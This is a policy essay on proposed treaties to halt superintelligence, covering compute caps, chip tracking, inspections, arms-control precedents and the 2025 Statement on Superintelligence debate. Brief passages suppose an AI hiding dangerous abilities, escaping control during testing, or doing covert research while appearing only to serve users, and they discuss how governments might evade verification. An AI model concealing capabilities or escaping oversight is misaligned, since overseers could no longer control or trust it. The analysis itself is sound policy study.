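*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) takes principles from the NPT and from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whose members give up chemical weapons and admit inspectors. The proposed treaty would classify AI systems by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. States would prohibit systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those above 10²¹, and ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little computing power they needed.

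Miotti's draft treaty leaves most of the verification for later. Governments would report where they keep large numbers of advanced chips, and would promise to negotiate in good faith on creating an agency to check compliance. The members of the BWC also put off verification, and they still have no inspectors. In another article of the draft, governments would promise to negotiate in good faith to end the AI arms race. The wording closely follows Article VI of the NPT, which is the promise in that treaty that the nuclear powers have done least to keep.

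The annotated draft that Yudkowsky and Soares published on If Anyone Builds It in 2025 sets up the agency in the treaty itself. Each member would have one vote in a conference of all members. A council of 15 would approve inspections and oversee the technical staff. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries, with no vetoes. The head of the technical staff could change the limits immediately if delay was dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

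MIRI's version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed in November 2025. It kept most of these rules but limited the council to the United States and China, at least at first. The council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. The researchers think these two countries could persuade or pressure almost everyone else. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

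MIRI's paper is also stricter about medium-sized training runs. Under the website's draft, a developer reports the run in advance, and it is approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. Under MIRI's, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. An inspector who found an unlisted technique would have evidence of illegal research.

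### Parts from older treaties

Yudkowsky and Soares attach precedents to each article of their draft. The table shows the main ones.

| Provision in the annotated draft | Precedent | What the precedent did |
|---|---|---|
| An agency with a conference, a council and a technical secretariat | Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has the same three bodies |
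| Challenge inspections of suspected sites | Chemical Weapons Convention | Gave each member the right to demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory |
| Numerical caps on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons |
| Limits below what countries already have | Washington Naval Treaty (1922) and START I (1991) | Required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, and the two superpowers to retire more than 4,000 warheads each |
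| Monitoring of chip factories | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years |
| Control of dangerous research | US Atomic Energy Act (1946) | Made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it |
| A ban ahead of the technology | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Prohibited the weapons before armies had used them widely |
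| Regular review conferences | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Brings its members together about every five years |

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the BWC only for its review conferences and do not cite human cloning. MIRI's paper does not include the BWC among the precedents for its first ten articles, and it mentions cloning there only in the laboratory sense, because the Asilomar conference prohibited copying dangerous spliced DNA. Campaigners use bioweapons and cloning to persuade the public that people can give up a technology, but neither case has inspection rules that treaty drafters could copy.

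Aaron Scher, first author of MIRI's paper, makes modest claims for the older treaties. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he used them to answer people who find the idea of a treaty on superintelligence crazy, but he warned against concluding that such a treaty would be normal or easy (Scher, 2025). He pointed out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and that the same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous. He also noted that most people don't yet fear AI as they fear nuclear or chemical weapons. In the paper, Scher and colleagues write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

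This caution is sensible, because AI inspectors could face the same problems as several of the older agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares favour numerical caps because they prevent arguments over vague words. The 1974 treaty capped nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which avoided that problem but led to a dispute over measurement. American officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their shock waves, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said that some had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so explosions there looked bigger than they were. The two governments measured tests at each other's sites in 1988, and the treaty did not come into force until 1990.

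A FLOP limit would need similar agreement on how to count. For instance, a developer can use one model to write training material for another. The drafts define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, so the computing power used to write the material arguably doesn't count towards the limit, even if it makes up most of the total.

The naval treaty strictly limited battleships but let navies build as many cruisers as they liked, up to 10,000 tons each, so they built many of about that size. AI developers who could not train larger models would likewise work on better algorithms or on getting more out of the models they had. The treaty also had no inspectors to weigh ships, and some governments understated the weight of theirs.

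Factory monitoring has a better record. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, so any such missile an inspector found was a violation. At one factory in each country, inspectors at the gate could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them, without entering the factory. These inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. Verifying an AI treaty would be harder, because the drafts allow AI chips and nobody can tell from the outside what a chip is calculating.

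### The limits and the arithmetic behind them

Both 2025 drafts set two thresholds. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run and accept monitoring. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal except for safe uses such as medical technology. The upper threshold is a tenth of the level at which the bill in the US House of Representatives would pause training. It is also about a third of the 3×10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

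Miotti's draft would have prohibited even the possession of a system above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 such models existed, and anyone could download many of them. The 2025 drafts therefore let people keep these models but forbid further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

A second rule limits hardware. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips from NVIDIA, would have to keep their chips at a site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher described an earlier version with a limit of eight. The drafters call all these numbers guesses that would need more study.

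Under the hardware limit, breaking the training limit would take a long time. An H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format that speeds up training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so 50 per cent of this rate is a realistic but optimistic estimate. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about 731 days, or two years.

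Larger hidden sites would be much faster. The next table applies the same arithmetic to them, generously assuming that each chip contributes as much at a large site as at a small one. The last column gives Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement of how easily governments could find a site of each size.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|
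| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A government could therefore break the cap in under two weeks at a site that others might not find. At 2025 prices the thousand chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies could also afford.

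However, a training run that broke the cap would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. A run a hundred times larger than the cap would take the same thousand chips more than three years. Inspectors would have that time to find the site if the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model did not fall.

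Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need a ninth as much after two years, and sixteen hidden chips could match the ability of today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in about 81 days. After four years, they could do so in nine days. A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

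The cap may already have lost some of its margin. If the trend in algorithmic efficiency has continued since August 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 would produce a model that would have needed more than 4×10²⁴ FLOP when the drafters chose the cap, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The agency could lower the cap each year, but it would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips, from sixteen to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong even if it were possible. Their alternative is to stop the research that makes algorithms more efficient.

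### Finding the chips

The best argument that governments could verify a ban is that new AI chips come from few enough suppliers to be tracked. A handful of companies design and manufacture the processors, and two or three dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need. Scher tentatively estimates that about three factories make all the processors. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

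Chips that companies already own are harder to trace, though large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. One H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. For smaller sites, governments would have to order owners to report their chips, then check sales records and question technicians. Under the annotated draft, members would have 120 days to gather all larger clusters into declared sites and would update the register every 90 days.

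Small errors in such a register would matter, as they do in plutonium accounting. Suppose a country owned chips equivalent to five million H100s and its register was accurate to within 1 per cent. As many as 50,000 could be missing, enough for fifty hidden sites of a thousand chips each. The fifty sites could not work together efficiently using ordinary training methods, which require chips to exchange large amounts of data at every step. Both drafts therefore also restrict research into training across scattered sites.

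Some of the errors might be deliberate. Scher worries that the United States and China would each "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrived, and put some of their best scientists on a secret project. A long negotiation would give them more time. The drafts also allow gentler inspection of military and intelligence data centres, because governments would not otherwise let foreigners near them. The concession is reasonable, but a government planning to cheat would probably do it there. The British, Russian and American visits to biological sites in the 1990s broke down over military laboratories.

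### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine whether the chips are being used for training or for inference, which means running a finished model. Under the drafts, people could keep using existing AI services, so the same machines might do both.

One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a typical large training run, each group processes different data, and after every step the groups exchange the changes each has calculated for the model. Groups that are only running a model to answer users' questions hardly need to communicate. With slow cables between them, the groups could still be used to answer questions but not to train a large model efficiently.

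Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare every calculation. The inspectors would then repeat a small sample on their own machines and compare the results. If the results match, the rest of the declaration is probably accurate. In principle, the chips could report their own activity, but a government that owns a chip can take it apart and tamper with it.

None of this is ready for use against a determined government. Scher describes the research as early-stage. Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study that MIRI's paper cites. They propose six largely independent kinds of check, from security features in the chips to protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But they also say that some of the technology does not exist yet or still needs testing. Yudkowsky and Soares use a 2024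 estimate that chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since.

In the meantime, the drafts require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell whether it is doing forbidden work. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off, which they can do fairly reliably because an idle data centre uses little power and produces little heat. This is the strongest reply in the drafts to critics who say that permitted and forbidden computation look alike. It makes verification much easier but means losing useful AI services, and governments would have to decide how many they were willing to lose.

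The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. In reinforcement learning, now a common way to improve a model, the system produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which makes much of this training look like ordinary use. More seriously, a capable enough model could do AI research while its owner appeared only to be running it. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares thought existing models were probably not good enough for this to matter much. They warned that verification would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments waited while models improved.

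Inspectors also cannot stop a government that decides to leave the treaty openly. The annotated draft requires a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it goes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they found no real precedent for this. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep the chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's data centres, but they leave the idea out of the draft.

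A safer treaty would require governments to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to respond. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect strong inspections to be enough. If they are wrong about inspections, their agreement would leave a government that withdrew with most of what it needs for a breakout.

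### Restricting research

Both 2025 drafts restrict research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. The annotated draft also restricts any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models, as well as research into AI that does not use machine learning. MIRI's paper would restrict work on methods only if it made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, or helped people evade inspection. Researchers could still develop AI for medical diagnosis or new materials, for example.

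Foreign inspectors would check the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some companies. Insiders who reported a secret project could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A large intelligence agency might be able to follow a good part of those 5,000 staff.

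Verification would have great difficulty detecting a few people trying out a new approach on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, but they think a determined intelligence service would notice any large project. The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence against them, since foreign governments learned its true scale only from defectors. An AI project would at least need chips and electricity, which are easier to detect than fermenters in a vaccine factory. Scher calls the research ban one of the weak points in the plan. He describes its verification as a "kitchen sink approach", meaning that inspectors would try everything and hope it worked.

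There is no good historical model for this part of the treaty. The arms control treaties in the table deal with weapons, ships and tests, and none required inspectors to verify a ban on ideas. The Atomic Energy Act did restrict ideas, but only in one country. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after Congress passed the act, helped by designs that spies had already supplied. Britain, which the act cut off from American nuclear data, tested its own in 1952. Secrecy may have slowed other countries, but it did not stop governments determined to build the weapon.

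The act may also be unconstitutional. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question.

Encryption is a closer comparison, because the American government was trying to control algorithms. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996. Yudkowsky and Soares list the export rules for encryption among their precedents, but those rules did not work well. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges.

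AI research is easier to restrict than encryption in one respect, because it depends on large numbers of chips. Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, but a better training method is of little use without those chips. Researchers also need them to find better methods, since many improvements can be tested only in large experiments. Chip controls would therefore slow research even if inspectors missed some of it. Most researchers would probably obey the law as well, particularly if governments paid them to do something else. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others opened a centre in Moscow that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad.

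A research ban could therefore slow algorithmic progress without ending it. If it cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, a ninefold improvement would take more than eight years instead of two. That would be a large benefit for a treaty meant to gain time. But the drafters have no evidence yet of how much a ban would slow progress, and inspectors might not know either, because the people with the best algorithms would be hiding them.

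The plan also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues note that by 2025 some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. If AI systems also took over most of the research, inspectors could learn little by interviewing staff and would have to monitor what every capable model was working on.

### Challenge inspections and the record of the CWC

Under the CWC, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected hidden site, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The annotated draft on If Anyone Builds It instead requires a majority of its council to approve an inspection. MIRI's paper requires consensus, so while the council consists only of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

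MIRI's researchers are probably right that neither government would give up that veto. They also rely on other methods. Both countries would receive all of the agency's data, run their own intelligence operations and have inspectors at declared sites. Refusing a challenge inspection would itself arouse suspicion. But these inspections are meant to settle suspicions, and after a refusal the other government would have to choose between tolerating a possible violation and acting on incomplete evidence.

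The drafts would require a government to admit inspectors within 24 hours, whereas entry can take about five days after notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention. While they waited, inspectors could watch the site and search departing vehicles. An operator could still erase a program in minutes, but would struggle to remove a thousand chips in a day without anyone noticing.

In the almost thirty years since the CWC came into force, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping a chemical weapons programme. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 countries used a milder procedure that gives a government ten days to answer questions, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

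Accusers have several reasons not to request an inspection. They may have to reveal how they learned of the site, and the accused government may retaliate with its own challenge. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. These reasons would all apply to AI, and the last would be especially strong, because a cheating government could move a model to another site before the inspectors arrived. The threat of inspection may still deter some governments from cheating, but nobody can measure that effect, and a threat that no one carries out for thirty years may lose credibility.

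The convention's routine inspections have been much more successful. Members declared 97 chemical weapons factories, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of most of them. They also confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023. Inspectors have visited ordinary chemical plants thousands of times without ruining the companies or giving away their secrets, which is good evidence that private industry can tolerate foreign inspectors.

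But chemical companies had less to lose than AI companies would. American manufacturers supported the convention, which let them keep making nearly all their products and helped separate their business from poison gas. Under the AI drafts, the leading companies would have to stop developing the more powerful models on which they have staked their future.

The CWC's worst failure involved weapons that a member did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. An international mission removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in Syria's account, but could not force the government to explain them. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian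 government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the CWC's members gave the OPCW its own power to identify attackers.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the 1998 American law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect as a precedent for imposing a treaty on private companies. Although the United States did more than any other country to promote inspections, the same law allows the president to refuse any inspection in the United States that might threaten national security. American officials would have a stronger case for using such an exemption at a leading AI data centre than at a chemical plant, and Chinese officials would probably insist on one too.

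## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the problem of definition

Inspectors can enforce a ban only if they know what to look for. The organisers of the largest campaign against superintelligence deliberately left open what that would be, and their critics think the question has no good answer.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement, a single sentence of thirty words, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

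A note above the sentence describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin wrote "most" instead of "essentially all". An AI that significantly outperformed all humans on 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but fall well short of the statement's.

The conditions are vague too. FLI did not say who would declare a consensus or how much public support would be enough. Stuart Russell, who signed, told FLI that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. His reading is generous, since the statement calls for a "prohibition", but it matches how FLI's president later defended the statement.

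The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed. The press release does not list the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. FLI's count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

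FLI published an American opinion poll at the same time, in which 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. On another question, 73 per cent favoured robust regulation and only 5 per cent supported the present lack of it. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is FLI's president, used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion, as an opponent of a race. The 64 per cent, still a clear majority, is a better measure of support for the statement.

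### The precedents Tegmark supplied

The statement cites no precedent, so its supporters supplied their own. About a week after the launch, Tegmark cited human cloning in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* to answer the idea that people will inevitably build anything that brings profit and power. He said he could make a great deal of money from a million improved clones of the interviewer, but that scientists and the public had decided in the 1970s that cloning was "disgusting" and could cost people control over their own species, and that bans followed. "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before," he concluded.

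Tegmark's history is not quite right, because the work that biologists paused in the 1970s was on spliced DNA, not human cloning. Cloning is also a poor example for his argument, which needed a lucrative technology that people gave up, because human cloning has never been profitable.

He did not mention cloning in his longest public defence of the statement, a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* also carried. There he compared AI with medicines, cars, aircraft, restaurants and nuclear reactors, all of which need some official approval. He also cited limits on gain-of-function research and the laws that stop private citizens from owning hydrogen bombs. He did not use the Biological Weapons Convention in either conversation. Bioweapons came up in the debate only as something an AI might help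 terrorists make.

### How a licence differs from a ban

Most of the examples in the debate involve licensing, in which an agency decides case by case and permits an activity to anyone who meets a standard. A prohibition closes the activity to everyone, however careful, until the legislature changes the law.

Licensing and a prohibition can have the same effect for a while. Tegmark expects that no company could yet show that it can control a superintelligence, so an agency would have to refuse every application. But the first company with convincing evidence would get its licence whether or not the public approved, just as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs without a public vote. Licensing therefore covers the statement's condition about safety but not the one about public buy-in.

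Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for nausea. It injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the FDA had not approved it. Tegmark wrongly said that it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The true story supports his argument better, because it shows that a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the company can prevent a harm that nobody has predicted. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Her early doubts were about nerve damage in adults, and she was already holding up the application when doctors abroad discovered the birth defects.

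The American cases also show that a licence can come too late. While its application was pending, the company sent millions of tablets to doctors, supposedly for trials, and some of them reached pregnant women. Congress tightened the rules on drug trials in 1962. In the debate Tegmark mostly discussed what a company should have to prove before it launches an AI, whereas the statement would prohibit development. If a superintelligence could escape while its makers were still testing it, requiring a licence to sell it would not protect anyone.

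Nuclear reactors are a better model, because a company needs permission before it starts building one. Tegmark said the builder must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. (The figure is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goal for each reactor and is not set by statute.) Engineers can calculate the risk because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

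A government can also license drugs and aircraft on its own, keeping unsafe ones out of its market whatever its neighbours do. It could not keep out the effects of an uncontrolled superintelligence built abroad, so these licensing precedents are little help to anyone seeking an international agreement.

### Tegmark against Ball

Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. His main objection was that a legislature would have to define superintelligence in a statute and would end up banning machines most people would want. He described a system that solves the great open problems of mathematics, compresses a century of science into five or ten years, and is better than anyone at legal reasoning and writing code. He expected something like it by about 2030 and saw no reason to think it dangerous. In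 practice, he said, a ban would mean that the government allowed GPT-6 and decided that GPT-7 was too scary.

Ball's imagined system might be legal under a ban that used the statement's wording. A machine could be the world's best mathematician and programmer and still be worse than many people at persuasion, or at running a business for a year. But nobody could be sure how a court would read "essentially all", and that uncertainty helps Ball's case.

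Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms they were unwilling to accept, such as the overthrow of the US government, and each company would have to convince independent experts that its system would not cause them. The FDA similarly asks for evidence about every side effect of a drug, then weighs the harms against the benefits, without a special rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs.

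Ball objected that a company cannot prove a negative. The aviation regulator checks positive statements about an aeroplane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and about how the manufacturer manages risk, rather than asking for proof that the aeroplane will never crash. Ball doubted that anyone could yet make such statements about a general-purpose AI, and he seems to be right, since AI developers have nothing like the failure records that reactor engineers have. Tegmark could accept this, because he wants applications for approval to fail until the science improves.

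But Tegmark's scheme only partly avoids the problem of definition. He proposed four classes of AI, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories, with very light rules for a translation program and strict ones for the most powerful systems. An official would have to decide which class a new model belonged to, perhaps before its training began. That would be almost as hard as deciding whether the model was a superintelligence.

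Ball also feared that an agency would go beyond preventing catastrophes. He expected that it would also have to consider jobs, and that industries and unions threatened by AI would use it to block useful products. He would not have worried much about a law that only required the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. Tegmark agreed that such an agency could become very political. He suggested starting with a single requirement, a quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the government.

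They disagreed most clearly about when to regulate. Ball wanted companies to release products, courts to make them pay for the damage, and standards to emerge from experience over a decade or more. Tegmark said that people had learned to live with fire and cars in this way, but that nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulate them after the first nuclear winter. Ball conceded that if an AI helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, its maker could never pay. For that danger he favoured controls at physical bottlenecks, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. He offered no equivalent for a machine that escaped human control, because he thought that very unlikely.

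Both men were asked how likely a catastrophe was if governments added no new rules. Ball said about 0.01 per cent, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot and did not take the concept seriously. Tegmark said more than 90 per cent. He cited a calculation he had made with three MIT students, in which a popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers one method under one model's assumptions, so it cannot support a forecast for the whole world.

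Part of the gap came from different views of self-improvement. Ball pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, without the process getting out of control. Tegmark answered that people were part of every one of those loops and slowed them down. A nuclear explosion shows how fast a loop can run without people, since each atom that splits causes others to split.

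Shapira concluded that their policies followed from these numbers, and that they would want similar rules if both put the risk at 25 per cent. Ball's record partly supports this. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step and did much better than earlier models at biology and hacking. Ball decided the risk had become concrete and supported a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year. But he said nobody had yet shown him a comparable path from an AI's abilities to human extinction.

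But a higher estimate would not remove his objection to the wording on lifting the ban. He argued that scientists cannot reach a consensus that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, and that if only an officially approved group may do that, the group has a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. He feared that a small class would control AI while most people had little power over their own lives, and he thought licensing would make this more likely. Tegmark was willing to wait twenty years and use controllable tools in the meantime. Researchers could study control on weaker systems during those years, though they would not know how far the results applied to stronger ones.

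On China, Ball thought the United States would suffer greatly if it slowed down alone. Tegmark distinguished a race to build powerful tools, which he wants America to win, from a race to release something nobody can control. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party cares too much about control to let a company build a machine that could overthrow it. His guess about the party's motives is plausible, but his argument holds only if Chinese leaders would recognise such a machine in time.

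Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. This was fair, because Tegmark had mainly defended a licensing agency. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, signed the statement but thought the constant comparison with the FDA supported Ball's claim that the statement would be hard to turn into good policy.

### Whether a campaign needs a definition

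Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collected the first reactions in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball had called the statement counterproductive and silly. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd, since Krishnan did not expect superintelligence soon. If Krishnan was right, a ban that applied only to superintelligence would have stopped nothing for years. The objection makes sense only if officials would also apply the ban to weaker systems, as people who worry about definitions expect.

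Other critics thought the ban would fail whatever it covered. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece whose writer considers building superintelligence a cosmic duty, predicted that research would move to China, rogue states and criminals. It also pointed out that no laboratory had obeyed FLI's 2023 letter. But that letter asked companies to stop voluntarily, so its failure is weak evidence that a law would fail.

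The statement's defenders argued that a movement can agree on an aim before anyone drafts a law. The blogger Scott Alexander said a vague declaration lets people discover how many others share their view, and specific plans can follow. Tegmark said reformers were right to condemn child labour before they had settled who counted as a child or what counted as labour. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He said the promise to wait for proof of safety troubled him, and he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the writers added that promise as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

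Tegmark's method is a normal way to start a campaign, but FLI's coalition could split over what to ban, as governments did over cloning at the United Nations. According to Tegmark, the retired admiral Mike Mullen signed because a loss of control would threaten national security. Bannon and others objected to a future in which workers live on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. Someone who fears mass unemployment has reason to ban AI that equals people at their jobs, while someone who fears a takeover might accept that AI and ban only far more capable systems.

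### A scale without a clear line

Outsiders can confirm the birth of a cloned child or the test of a nuclear bomb, but no such event would mark the arrival of superintelligence. AI systems improve gradually and unevenly, so one may be far better than any person at arithmetic but worse than a child at remembering what happened last week. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected gradual, messy improvements that would blur the line between narrow AI, built for one kind of task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of what people can.

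Tegmark cited a test he had worked on with Bengio and others, which scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Such a score helps track progress, but it does not show where danger begins, and testers can calculate it only for a model that already exists. If danger began at 90 per cent, a developer whose last model scored 80 could train one that scored 95 and learn this only afterwards.

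The words have also become less precise as companies use them for marketing. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that would bring in $100 billion. Ball borrowed a comparison from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a driver can set out for "Chicago" but needs an exact address once near the city. Ball took this as a reason to wait for better concepts before passing a law. Supporters of a ban can answer that lawmakers need to decide where development should stop before it reaches superintelligence.

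### Four ways to define the thing to be banned

The statement defines superintelligence by comparing AI with people, which is easy to understand and requires no theory of how AI works. But because the definition requires a system to outperform all humans on essentially all tasks, a system could become dangerous before it met the definition. A machine that was superhuman at hacking, biology and persuasion would not qualify if it were poor at enough other things.

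The annotated treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition would allow Ball's harmless mathematician but ban the dangerous hacker. However, nobody can safely test for this ability, and an AI that had it might hide it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but that no one can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training, so they limit computing power instead.

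Even the word "AI" was hard to define. The definition, adapted from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, may be broad enough to include a spellchecker. It is deliberately broad because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to reach superintelligence by some other method.

*A Narrow Path*, the twenty-year plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, aims to stop development at an earlier point. According to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it led to proposals for national laws that would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and certain precursors, such as AI that can hack or do AI research on its own. Companies would have to show that a system would not use a forbidden capability before they ran it. The word "deliberate" makes the main ban depend on purpose, like the general purpose criterion in the Biological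 Weapons Convention. A company could therefore say that it only wanted a better assistant, but the ban on precursors is meant to cover such a company too.

Precursors are easier to observe than superintelligence. An inspector can see whether a system breaks into a computer in a test, for example. But some precursors are already useful. The blogger starship006 (2024) reviewed the plan and listed its four conditions: no AI that improves AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no unbounded AI, and a limit on general intelligence to keep systems below the superhuman level. The reviewer thought these conditions would be costly and unpopular. Programmers use AI to write all kinds of code, including code that trains other models. A strict ban on AI improving AI would stop much of that work, while a loose one could allow the runaway process that Miotti's team fears.

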